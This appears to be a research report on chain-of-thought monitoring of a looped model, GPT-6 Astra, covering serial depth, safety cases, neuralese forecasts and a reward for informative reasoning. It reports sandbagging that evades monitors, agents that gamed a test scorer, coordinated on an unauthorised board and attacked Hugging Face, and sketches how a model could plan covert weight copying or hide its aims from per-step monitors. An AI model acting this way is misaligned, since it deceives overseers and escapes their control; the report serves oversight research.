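Researchers outside the companies can run only small versions of such a test. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of looped architectures on monitorability as largely unexplored. The paper compares looped models with ordinary ones and also varies the number of loops in Ouro, which it describes as the only known open family that allows this and reasons well. Varying the loops keeps the parameters fixed, which removes differences in training. But a model that runs fewer loops than it trained with is also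 weaker, so a change in its text could reflect lost ability as well as lost depth.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't calculate the model's depth from Pachocki's figure, because it is a multiple of GPT-4's depth, which OpenAI has never published. Redwood Research recommends that companies with secret architectures state their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, and calculate both depths in the same way.

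OpenAI measured the fall in monitorability against GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-4 is also the wrong baseline for explaining it. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers, Sol has 80, and Astra has an effective 240. Astra would then be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth but three times as deep as Sol. Redwood Research considers something like this plausible. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as those models. It is equally possible that the increase was smaller.

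Outsiders also don't know which layers Astra repeats, how many times, or whether the number varies. Geiping and colleagues' design lets a network loop more on some tokens than on others. If a model used 120 layer runs for most tokens and 2,000 for a few hard ones, its average depth would look reassuringly low, even though a hidden plan could form on the hard tokens. Redwood therefore considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure to track. Pachocki doesn't specify in his post whether his figure is a maximum.

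Testing Astra's behaviour can't fill these gaps. A jump in ability without a chain of thought could come from loops, better data or memorised answers. The UK AI Security Institute also didn't finish its tests of Astra's monitorability in agentic tasks before the release. The OpenAI safety overview reports that monitorability fell but doesn't mention the architecture.

### Where extra depth becomes neuralese

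Ordinary, looped and latent models can be compared by their opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between one readable point and the next. Redwood's rule of thumb gives a depth of about 8,600 for a single pass through a 100-layer transformer with a width of 8,192 and a long context. Looping the whole stack multiplies this depth by the number of loops, and passing vectors from step to step multiplies it by the number of steps.

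The example is again a plan of 5,000 dependent steps, with one step per layer. The last column gives the fewest tokens the plan must pass through before the model can finish it.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| One run before each token | 8,600 | 49 |
| Two runs | 17,200 | 24 |
| Four runs | 34,400 | 12 |
| Ten runs | 86,000 | 4 |
| Fifty runs | 430,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 latent steps, as in a scaled-up Coconut | 8,600,000 | 0 |

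No single depth marks the point where a looped model starts reasoning in neuralese. The model can do a fixed amount of reasoning before it has to write a token, so whether it has to write depends on the length of the plan. With two runs, it still has to write at least 24 tokens to work out this plan. With fifty, it doesn't have to write any, so for this plan it might as well be reasoning in neuralese, although a longer plan would still force it to write.

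The fundamental change comes when something other than readable text carries results from the top of the network back to the bottom, so that depth has no fixed limit and grows with the length of the reasoning. A model with any number of layers can then reason indefinitely without writing. This is the clearest place to draw the line, and Astra, as Pachocki describes it, has not crossed it.

A model past that line may still produce text. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design by Wang and colleagues, the network can pass vectors forward alongside its tokens, so it could write a fluent chain of thought while doing its actual reasoning in the vectors. Under Redwood's rule, invented tokens have the same effect as vectors. If developers add new symbols to the vocabulary without restricting how the model uses them, the symbols start with no human meaning, so each one the model writes adds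 to the depth. Memories that a model stores as activations and later reads back would also count.

Even well before that line, we can judge whether an increase in depth is large by past standards. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model needs about 16 times as many active parameters to become twice as deep. Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling would increase depth by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth would take about three and a half years to double and more than eleven to grow tenfold, whereas looping the whole model twice doubles it in one release.

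With four runs, our 100-layer network would exceed a depth of 34,000. Redwood would be surprised to find any closed model above that depth, so it is a sensible warning level, though crossing it wouldn't by itself amount to neuralese.

The measure can mislead near the boundary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, performs two long normalization procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds 100 to the count, for a total of 12,200, which is most of the model's count. But each works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so no dangerous thinking could happen there. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition. Kimi K3 is a more ambiguous case, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. An unusual form of attention makes it deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Errors of this size could make two runs hard to distinguish from three, but not from a thousand.

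Adding depth by going from two runs to ten requires more computing power and probably some retraining, but no new kind of network. Replacing the token with a vector, the other way to add depth, still means losing parallel training, and that has so far made it unattractive at large scale.

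## What strategic reasoning could happen without revealing text?

A network with more layers, or with better training for each pass, can do more between one written token and the next. The danger depends on what kinds of reasoning it can do there without writing them down. Researchers worry most about strategic reasoning, which here means working out how to pursue a hidden aim given what overseers know and will do. For example, a model is reasoning strategically if it considers whether anyone will read the code before special-casing a badly written test, but not if it simply special-cases the test.

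Some strategies take much more thought than others. One model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge so that its developer will release it with fewer restrictions. Another might try to copy its own weights out of the company undetected. Each has to recognize its situation, choose a goal, make a plan and carry it out, but the second model has far more to work out.

### Which parts need long computation

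A model notices its situation mostly through recognition, which a network does well in a single pass. If it can identify a programming language from a few lines, it can probably also recognize that a prompt looks like a safety test. Models often write this down anyway. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. These figures don't include any cases where a model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

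A model may need no computation to choose an aim. If training has made it eager to pass tests, it brings that aim to every task. Weighing one aim against another can take longer, but doesn't have to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face often joined a group project without deliberating much about whether it would help with their own task.

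Planning is the part of strategic reasoning most likely to need many dependent steps, because the answer to one question changes the next. Suppose overseers check the logs every morning, so the model plans to copy its weights at night. Large transfers at night set off an alarm, so the copying has to be slow. But a slow transfer will still be running when the overseers check the logs, so the model needs a new plan. Deliberately failing a test doesn't require this kind of planning, because the model only has to identify the right answer and give a different one.

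A model can carry out a plan over hundreds of actions without any long stretch of unbroken thought. After each action it sees the result and works out the next move. Files, tool outputs and the record of its earlier actions serve as its working memory. People can read this record too, but it shows what the model did and not why. The model may need to write out its reasoning again when something goes wrong and it has to change the plan.

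OpenAI's sabotage tests fit this division. In an isolated reconstruction of OpenAI's systems, testers asked models to do ordinary programming work while secretly carrying out a harmful task. Sometimes the models got step-by-step instructions for the harmful task, and sometimes they had to find a method themselves. When a monitor read only the models' reasoning, Astra escaped detection much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, particularly with the instructions. Presumably Astra then had less to work out in writing because the testers had already planned the task.

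### The bounding argument

If a model can't do a harmful task without text, and a monitor would catch it using text for that purpose, the harm it can do unnoticed is limited. Schulz makes this argument most clearly in his October 2025 roadmap for safety cases. In a safety case, a developer explains why it believes an AI system won't cause a catastrophe.

The easiest safety case to make is an inability case, which argues that the system can't cause a catastrophe. Developers have mostly relied on such cases, but they stop working as models improve. A control case argues instead that the developer's safeguards would stop the system from causing one. Schulz combines the two. Testers first show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, then show that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning that the chain of thought makes possible.

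To rule out a model copying its own weights, testers would need to show that the model fails to do so without written reasoning, and that the monitor flags written reasoning about copying them. This covers only one kind of harm, and Schulz notes that a full safety case has to cover every route to catastrophe, with a different safeguard for any route without readable reasoning.

The argument can hold even if the text is incomplete or dishonest, as long as the model can't hide dangerous reasoning from the monitor. The model may fill its chain of thought with irrelevant remarks or think silently about harmless things. Experiments in which a model leaves out a hint that influenced its answer therefore don't directly refute the argument.

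Both halves of the argument need numbers. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts without text, and the monitor misses 2% of attempts that use text. The chance that a single attempt succeeds unnoticed is then at most 2%, whichever way the model tries. Repeated attempts are a different matter. A model that uses text will probably lose its chance after the first attempt, because the developer catches it and shuts it down. But a failed attempt without text may look like an ordinary mistake. If the model can make 1,000 of these, the chance that at least one succeeds is

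1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For a model that handles millions of tasks a day, testers would have to show that it succeeds extremely rarely without written reasoning. They may overestimate this ability if they forbid written reasoning but let the model think in its answer. They may underestimate it if they fail to get the model's best performance, for example if the model could have used meaningless filler tokens for extra computation but didn't.

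Experimenters test the second half by trying to get the model to reason about something forbidden without the monitor noticing, as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues did in 2025. Schulz argues that if a monitor has to work in everyday use, testers should give the model any advice on hiding its reasoning that a prompt could contain, since the model will probably come across such advice eventually. If the monitor only has to work during pre-release testing, the developer can keep such advice away from the model, and a milder test may be enough.

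### Testing the argument on Astra

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needed to write out. It gave the model programming work and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to include the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it couldn't solve them in one pass. Sol failed almost completely on some of these problems when they were the secret task, although it could usually solve them as its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed the mathematics.

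OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't use unrelated text to hide reasoning that its result depends on. This is good evidence for the second half of the safety case, but the test favoured the monitor, which had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics. A long calculation also stands out in the middle of programming work. A secret task that resembled the official one would have been harder to spot.

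Monitoring also requires reasoning text that is clear enough to interpret. AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning is generally understandable, but it is more compressed than Sol's and has more unclear phrases. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI also found preliminary evidence that the text becomes harder to read in later turns of long tasks.

The results were much worse for deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the chains of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's.

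OpenAI also tried the first layer of its regular monitoring system, which has access to the whole record. On the multiple-choice test, it caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model, so part of the problem predates Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Sandbagging is hard to catch because it needs little planning and involves no incriminating action. A wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, and a developer who had never seen the model score 84.8% would take 68.9% for its real ability. Sabotage is easier to detect because the harmful action is in the record. When OpenAI gave a specialised monitor the full record of the sabotage tests, including the actions, Astra almost never evaded detection.

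These tests mostly measured what Astra can do when someone tells it to. In one test, however, Astra's reasoning became less revealing without any instruction to hide it. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the testers mentioned this monitor to Astra, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning, so Astra evidently didn't need it for that task. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

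Sandbagging, or failing on purpose, also undermines the first half of the safety case. Testers remove the chain of thought and, if the model fails the task, conclude that it can't do the task without it, but a sandbagging model can produce the same result. A model could also pretend to be bad at hiding its reasoning. Schulz considers this a potentially critical weakness, and when he wrote, no experiments had shown that the proposed remedies work.

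To check for a related problem, OpenAI asked Astra to make itself easier or harder to monitor. Astra could make itself harder to monitor, but apparently not easier. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could still mislead its developer by behaving normally in tests and hiding more of its reasoning afterwards.

### Plans that fit between the two halves

The safety case covers a model that writes nothing about its plan and one that writes something revealing. A model might also write notes that help with the plan but reveal nothing. Suppose the model that wants to copy its weights has a legitimate job making backups. It writes down file sizes, network speeds and the hours when each server is busy, which it needs for both the backups and the copying. Only the thought that connects these notes to the hidden aim would reveal the plan, and that thought may fit into a single forward pass.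 Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment showed on a harmless task that a model can need its text to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer.

A defender of the safety case can reply that innocent notes help the model only where its plan overlaps with honest work. If the copying requires access that the backup job doesn't, the model has to work out how to get it, and either its notes or its actions should show this. Astra's failure to hide its mathematics supports this reply. But the reply is more convincing when a plan departs from the job in twenty such ways than when it does so in one.

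A model could also pursue an aim without an overall plan. At each step, it could choose whichever reasonable-looking option slightly favours that aim. No single choice would need much thought, and none would look bad to a monitor that examined each choice separately.

A model that works this way, without foresight, will miss strategies that require a setback now for a gain later. It also gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If each of 40 steps has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. That figure assumes the chances are independent, but a monitor that misses one small step will probably miss similar ones. Detection therefore depends on a monitor that looks for patterns across the whole record.

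Reinforcement learning can turn a strategy that works into a habit, which the model can then follow without planning it afresh. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. By the time of the attack in July, an agent may not have needed to think much before setting one up.

However, a model can act on a habit without writing any text, so tests without a chain of thought can in principle reveal it. Developers can also watch for it during training, while the model is still learning what works. And a habit is less useful in an unfamiliar situation, such as the first attempt to get past a particular company's defences. These are good reasons to expect complicated new plans to still need deliberation. They give less assurance about a simple habit, because testers may never recreate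 the situation that triggers it.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far that serious misconduct over many steps still leaves readable traces. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to look for ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

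Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Greenblatt as saying that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

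The text was especially useful for learning why the agents acted as they did. The investigators had an AI system examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. Without the text, one might have thought from the agents' actions that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

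Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. Another coordinated hundreds of other agents over several days, and wrote in its chain of thought about delegating work and avoiding duplicate effort. These agents planned how to get past a form of oversight, and people could read that planning afterwards.

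The investigators used AI classifiers to look for such passages in transcripts that OpenAI hadn't selected for suspicious thoughts. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location, which appears whenever an agent used the board. This selection therefore can't explain why so many agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

But the incident is better evidence of the models' habits than of what they needed to write. The agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer, which they believed would check their actions. At least 20% clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, yet they didn't seem interested in changing their chains of thought. The investigators suggest that OpenAI's policy of not grading chains of thought may have taught the models not to worry about them. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving humans. An agent that expected people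 to read its reasoning would have had more reason to keep its plan out of it.

Astra's abilities also played little or no part. As far as the investigators could tell, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest ran on Sol, which can do much less than Astra without a chain of thought.

Even this fairly open text was hard to use. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators left much of the reading to copies of Sol, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any. Some passages remained unclear. In one, they weren't sure whether an agent planned to intercept its own commands or the scorer's.

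The readable traces also didn't stop the attack as it happened. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI says it is putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring so that it can intervene faster.

### From mathematics to scheming

After Astra's release, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). AISI provisionally estimates Astra's no-CoT time horizon on such problems at about half an hour. This estimate does not show that Astra can scheme for half an hour without writing anything.

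Those thirty minutes are human working time, and a person may spend most of them finding an approach that a model recognises at once. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* instead measures steps that each depend on the one before. It estimates that Astra can do 7.2 consecutive arithmetic steps in a single pass, against 4.1 for the next best models. The author relied heavily on AI for the research and warns that the exact numbers depend somewhat on the measurement setup. If they are roughly right, Astra's lead is less than twofold, far smaller than the jump in AISI's horizon from Sol to Astra. Seven steps are plenty for failing a question on purpose but few for a plan that has to anticipate several countermeasures, especially since a step in a plan may be harder than adding two numbers.

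A time horizon also describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. A schemer needs to be more reliable than that if one mistake would expose it. With the simple curve from the section on training and no-CoT ability, with h = 30 minutes and b = 1, a model reaches 95% reliability only on problems of about

30 × (1/0.95 − 1) ≈ 1.6 minutes.

The real curve may have a different slope, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

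A competition problem also includes all the information needed to solve it. But a model planning against its overseers has to find out what they monitor and how they respond, which usually requires actions that leave a record.

All this suggests that the mathematics figure overstates how much Astra could scheme without text, but the figure could also understate it. People have written a great deal about lying, persuasion and office politics, so a model may recognise a good deceptive move, or guess what a supervisor will believe, without step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore be better at short social strategies without text than its mathematics horizon suggests.

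The best way to address this uncertainty is to test the harmful tasks directly. Schulz proposes running the usual dangerous-capability evaluations without a chain of thought, so that nobody has to estimate performance on those tasks from the mathematics horizon. A sudden rise in that horizon, like the one AISI found for Astra, would then be a warning to repeat the evaluations before relying on old results. OpenAI says that Astra can do a much larger set of tasks without reasoning in text, so the improvement probably isn't limited to mathematics, but the system card gives a horizon only for competition problems.

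The half-hour estimate makes it plausible that Astra can make short covert decisions without writing about them, and the sandbagging tests support this more directly. The estimate provides little evidence about whether Astra could plan a long operation against people who are watching for it.

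## Forecasts that laboratories will abandon text reasoning

A model could plan a long covert operation far more easily if its developer stopped requiring it to reason in words. Since early 2025, forecasters have given dates and probabilities for that change. Their forecasts are hard to compare because they describe different events, and GPT-6 Astra fits some of the descriptions but not others.

### A scenario and several small markets

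*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives the best-known date. In it, a fictional company's models start using neuralese in March 2027. By then, thousands of automated researchers are improving the company's algorithms, and one of their breakthroughs adds a "higher-bandwidth thought process" to the model's text scratchpad. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attached no probability to the month. The date is part of one scenario they found plausible, and it depends on the scenario's other forecast that AI will already be speeding up AI research.

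Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, included neuralese in a list of takeaways from it, and a Manifold user created a market based on that item. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and readers treat the price as a probability. The market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, is about whether a state-of-the-art model that millions of people use will think this way by the end of 2030. The price was 86% on 4 November 2025 and had fallen to 70% by 1 February 2026.

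That drop in price is weak evidence that informed people changed their minds. Only 22 people had traded in the market by February, and they had exchanged fewer than 300 units of play money since November, so one or two people could have moved the price.

Schulz's safety-case roadmap came with its own markets. Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* covers the first leading model to switch, and Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* covers the last. Their prices in late 2025 were:

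| Deadline | At least one, October | All, October | At least one, December | All, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 28% | 34% | 38% | 34% |
| January 2028 | 52% | 59% | 54% | 55% |
| January 2030 | 83% | 83% | 87% | 69% |

If all leading models use neuralese, then at least one does, so "all" can't be more likely than "at least one". Yet the October prices for 2027 and 2028 implied that it was. At the time, the "at least one" market on Manifold had three traders and the "all" market had one.

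Another Manifold market, *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?*, covered nearly the same event and had one trader in July 2025. Its prices were 33% for some leading models and 41% for all of them, which implied a 74% chance that at least one would use chains of thought not made of tokens by the end of 2026. The other market's price was 28% three months later.

Somewhat more people have bet on latent reasoning. Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* stood at 13% in October 2025, less than three months before its deadline. In April 2026, Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* had 16 traders and prices of 39% for January 2027, 57% for January 2028 and 65% for January 2029.

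The forecasting site Metaculus combines people's predictions without having them bet. In August 2025, 13 people had answered its question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025). Their median date was 19 June 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 18 September 2026 and about a tenth after the start of 2030. By November, 49 people had answered, and the estimate was 1 December 2027.

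Fabien Roger, who ran the paraphrasing tests on Claude, set up a prediction market on Manifold without a fixed date. *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* is about the first AI system that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold. The market probability of a yes was 56% in May 2025, according to Manifold, and 47% in December. The 53% probability of a no covers more than neuralese, because Roger also requires the system to use at least a million serial operations for an answer. A system that used fewer would count as a no even if it wrote every step in English.

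All these prices date from before Astra.

### What researchers expected

Researchers have given few probabilities, and most of their statements are about what would happen if companies continued in a certain direction.

Hao, who developed Coconut with colleagues at Meta, expected latent reasoning to need more time and research to become mainstream. He thought leading companies were unlikely to adopt it early because they had invested heavily in existing designs and would have to re-engineer them. *Quanta Magazine* reported his views in 2025, according to the forum post *Popular science article in Quanta Mag article on "Reasoning in Latent Space"*. *My AI Predictions for 2027* also forecasts that language models will still use text-based chains of thought in 2027. This forecast is part of a broader prediction that language models will plateau, so readers who doubt the plateau have less reason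 to accept it.

The research group Aether produced a more detailed assessment in 2025, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. One of its less familiar arguments against a transition concerns training time. A deeper network needs more time for each update, and companies rarely train for more than six months. At 10 seconds per update, about 1.6 million updates fit into that period, but if doubling the depth raises the time to 20 seconds, only about 800,000 fit. A company can compensate by using more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount this helps very little.

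The essay also argues that researchers have known for 30 years that recurrence makes training unstable, so they would probably have found an easy solution by now if one existed. It reaches no confident conclusion, but is slightly more optimistic about text than the 47% in Roger's market.

Kokotajlo's only number comes second-hand. S.K., a commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, quotes him as suggesting "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. Over five years, that would come to

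1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%.

Neuralese was only one of his examples of such a breakthrough, so his figure for neuralese alone would be lower. But a company could adopt a modest form of neuralese to save money without getting superhuman programmers. The 8% is therefore compatible with a high probability of adoption.

After the September report about Astra's loops, Greenblatt, Alex Mallen and Rob Miles all worried about where the technique could lead. Mallen thought that continuing with it would probably produce models that could reason privately for any length of time. He expected that within years or even months, such models would learn concepts that people fundamentally don't understand. Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, predicted that OpenAI would say it was using only a little neuralese and then steadily increase the amount. None of the three estimated the probability that companies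 would continue.

A researcher who posts as xuan was less worried. A model that ran the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token would have been alarming, but xuan thought this quite unlikely because it would be hard to train. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth later supported that judgement.

OpenAI's researchers have mostly made predictions about monitoring. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness, expected monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible development quite soon. Even if both are right, companies may not abandon text, because monitoring could fail while every model still writes English. Korbak wanted companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model, but he didn't say how likely he thought that was.

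### The same model under different definitions

Manifold's latent-space market has the loosest condition of these forecasts. A model qualifies if it computes a vector and then runs the same weights on that vector at least once before writing a word, even if it also reasons in text. In November 2025, the market's creator confirmed that a block of layers that runs repeatedly would count. Astra therefore meets this condition if *The Information* was right about its recurrent depth. The creator must also judge Astra to be the state of the art in reasoning, and its strength in mathematics gives it a good claim to that. If Astra meets both requirements, the market should resolve yes for January 2027 and both later dates.

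The markets from Schulz's roadmap also require an architecture that allows a vector to pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. Astra uses few loops, but it might still qualify if its architecture allows any number. Geiping and colleagues trained their network with varying numbers of loops, and whoever runs it can choose the number. Such a network arguably qualifies even when it loops only twice, and the July 2025 market lists their design as an example that would count. A network that always loops twice would not qualify. OpenAI hasn't revealed which kind Astra is.

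The market based on *AI 2027* depends mainly on whether humans can follow the model's thinking. Its creator would probably count a chain of thought that became unintelligible during training as a yes, although an ordinary transformer can produce one without loops. Thinking in a mixture of text, images and video would probably count too, even though people can look at images. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, which suggests the market will resolve to no. The creator also expects to defer to Scott Alexander if he writes about the subject. Alexander has since described loops like Astra's as a workaround for adding layers, which also suggests a no.

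Two other markets are about text that people can't understand. Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via linguistic drift be demonstrated* counts strange language only if removing it lowers the model's performance, so o3's odd use of "disclaim" would not qualify just because it looks strange. Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated* covers normal words that express concepts human experts can't follow. In May 2026, this second market had two traders and stood at 24% for January 2027 and 34% for January 2030. Aether's essay does not count drifting language as neuralese.

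In Roger's market, a system primarily uses text if it never does more than 100,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through something a person can read. He counts four such operations per transformer layer, so if Astra had an effective depth of 240 layers, it would do about 960 between tokens, or roughly 1% of the limit. Aether's essay lowers the limit to 10,000 and counts five operations per layer, which would put the same network at 1,200, or about 12% of the limit.

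These limits allow a lot of hidden planning. A 100-layer network that ran all its layers fifty times before each token could finish the 5,000-step plan from the section on architectures without writing anything. By Roger's count, it would do 20,000 operations between tokens, so it could still count as primarily using text. By Aether's count, it would do 25,000, which is over Aether's limit.

| What has to happen | Would Astra count? |
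|---|---|
| The model reuses weights at least once between words | Yes, if it has recurrent depth |
| The architecture allows an arbitrary number of loops between tokens | Depends on unpublished details |
| Humans can't follow the model's thinking | Probably not |
| The model exceeds 10,000 or 100,000 serial operations between readable points | No, if Pachocki's figure is right |

The definition can matter more to a forecaster's score than a fairly large change in the forecast. One standard method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A lower score is better. Someone who gave 38% for at least one neuralese model by January 2027 would score

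(1 − 0.38)² ≈ 0.38

if Astra counts, but only

0.38² ≈ 0.14

if neither it nor any other model does. A forecaster who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

### How the forecasts have fared

Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, said after the report about Astra that things were going faster than in the scenario. Astra came out about six months before March 2027. After Pachocki's clarification, Larsen said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. He didn't explicitly withdraw the comparison with the timetable, but it depended on the assumption he had given up.

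The neuralese in the scenario goes well beyond anything OpenAI has acknowledged. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a passage from the scenario in which even the model's long-term memory is "a bundle of vectors instead of text". Carroll said the belief that OpenAI uses neuralese models is false. Astra therefore doesn't fulfil the prediction early, but it makes it somewhat more plausible because it suggests that a leading company can use recurrence in its best model. The loss of parallel training remains the scenario's main technical obstacle, since using a fixed number of loops avoids that problem without solving it.

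If Astra counts as using neuralese recurrence, Metaculus forecasters expected the technique too late. In August 2025 they gave only a 25% chance that it would arrive by 18 September 2026, and Astra was released on 3 September 2026. If Astra doesn't count, their later estimate of December 2027 could still be right.

People who expected no rapid change did well on the earliest deadlines. No leading company was known to use latent reasoning at the start of 2026 or in July. The forecast probabilities had been 13% on Manifold for the first date and 22% in both versions of the "at least one" market for the second. Hao's expectation held up less well, because OpenAI reportedly adopted recurrent depth, which the *Quanta* article also covered, within about a year and a half. His reasoning still holds for Coconut itself, which no leading company is known to use.

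Astra also weakens Aether's argument from past failures, but mostly as it applies to looping. Running the same layers twice doesn't show that a company can train a model to carry thoughts in vectors over thousands of steps.

The forecast that has fared worst concerns how much models can do without written reasoning, not their architecture. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues projected that models could reach a no-CoT time horizon of 25 minutes by 2030 if trends continued, and warned that monitoring might become substantially less effective even without neuralese. By September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had already provisionally estimated Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes.

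Greenblatt, a co-author of that study, had separately published a faster trend, under which a model would reach 25 minutes around the start of 2028. Even if contamination inflated Astra's estimate and its true horizon is only 15 minutes, Greenblatt's trend wouldn't have reached 15 minutes until mid-2027.

Most of the markets are about when companies will replace or supplement text. Meanwhile, models that still write text have become able to do more reasoning without writing it out. Someone mainly worried about hidden reasoning could have followed the neuralese odds closely and missed this change.

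### Signs that would change the odds

Figures for maximum depth, rather than average depth, would be the most direct evidence. Suppose a company doubled the depth of each new flagship, starting from 240 effective layers. By Aether's count, the number of serial operations between tokens would rise from 1,200 to 9,600 after three doublings and pass 10,000 with the fourth. Reaching Roger's higher limit would take seven. Two consecutive flagship releases that each doubled the depth would be a much stronger sign than Astra alone, while several releases that stayed near Redwood's estimate of 22% a year for ordinary scaling would lower the odds.

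Comparing looped models at equal compute would show whether companies have a reason to use more loops. Saving compute with two loops doesn't guarantee a further saving with eight. Laboratories should be more likely to abandon text reasoning if models with eight or sixteen loops keep solving more hard problems than models with two at the same total compute, and less likely if the advantage disappears after a few loops. The diminishing returns that Geiping and colleagues found favour text reasoning for now.

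A further shift of computing power from pretraining to later training would also raise the odds of full neuralese. Aether's essay says companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts. Suppose neuralese multiplied the computing power needed for pretraining by ten and added nothing for reinforcement learning. With 100 units of pretraining and one of reinforcement learning, the total would rise from 101 to 1,001. With 50 units of each, it would rise from 100 to 550. That is still a large increase, so a successful method of converting an ordinary model to neuralese after pretraining would raise the odds more than this shift would.

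Outsiders can count the loops in open-weight models because the developers publish the trained parameters. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* stood at 29%. The question required evidence from two standard reasoning benchmarks, which would be a sensible condition for future releases too. The open Ouro models are small, so they provide little evidence about the largest models. If a leading open-weight model used many loops and beat ordinary models of similar cost, other companies could copy it immediately. The odds that laboratories will abandon text reasoning should fall if several well-funded developers tried looped models and went back to ordinary transformers.

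Commitments would lower the odds that laboratories abandon text reasoning only if they ruled something out. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", unless it has new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment generalizes. OpenAI doesn't state the limit or what would count as demonstrating this. A published maximum model depth that outside auditors could check would be much stronger evidence, especially if the company kept to it after a rival released a deeper and cheaper model.

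## Ways to keep hard reasoning in readable text

Length penalties, graders and random drift can all make a chain of thought less informative, even if nobody intends it. In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues described a training stage meant to make it more informative by rewarding a model for writing reasoning that reveals what it is about to do. The training involves no monitor, so the model doesn't practice fooling one.

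### Rewarding text that predicts the output

The reward is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the chain of thought and the output that follows it. For a prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with a chain zᵢ and an output oᵢ. The training procedure then works out how probable each output would have been after each of the n chains. Attempt i earns

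rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. A chain earns a high reward if its output is much more probable after it than after the average chain.

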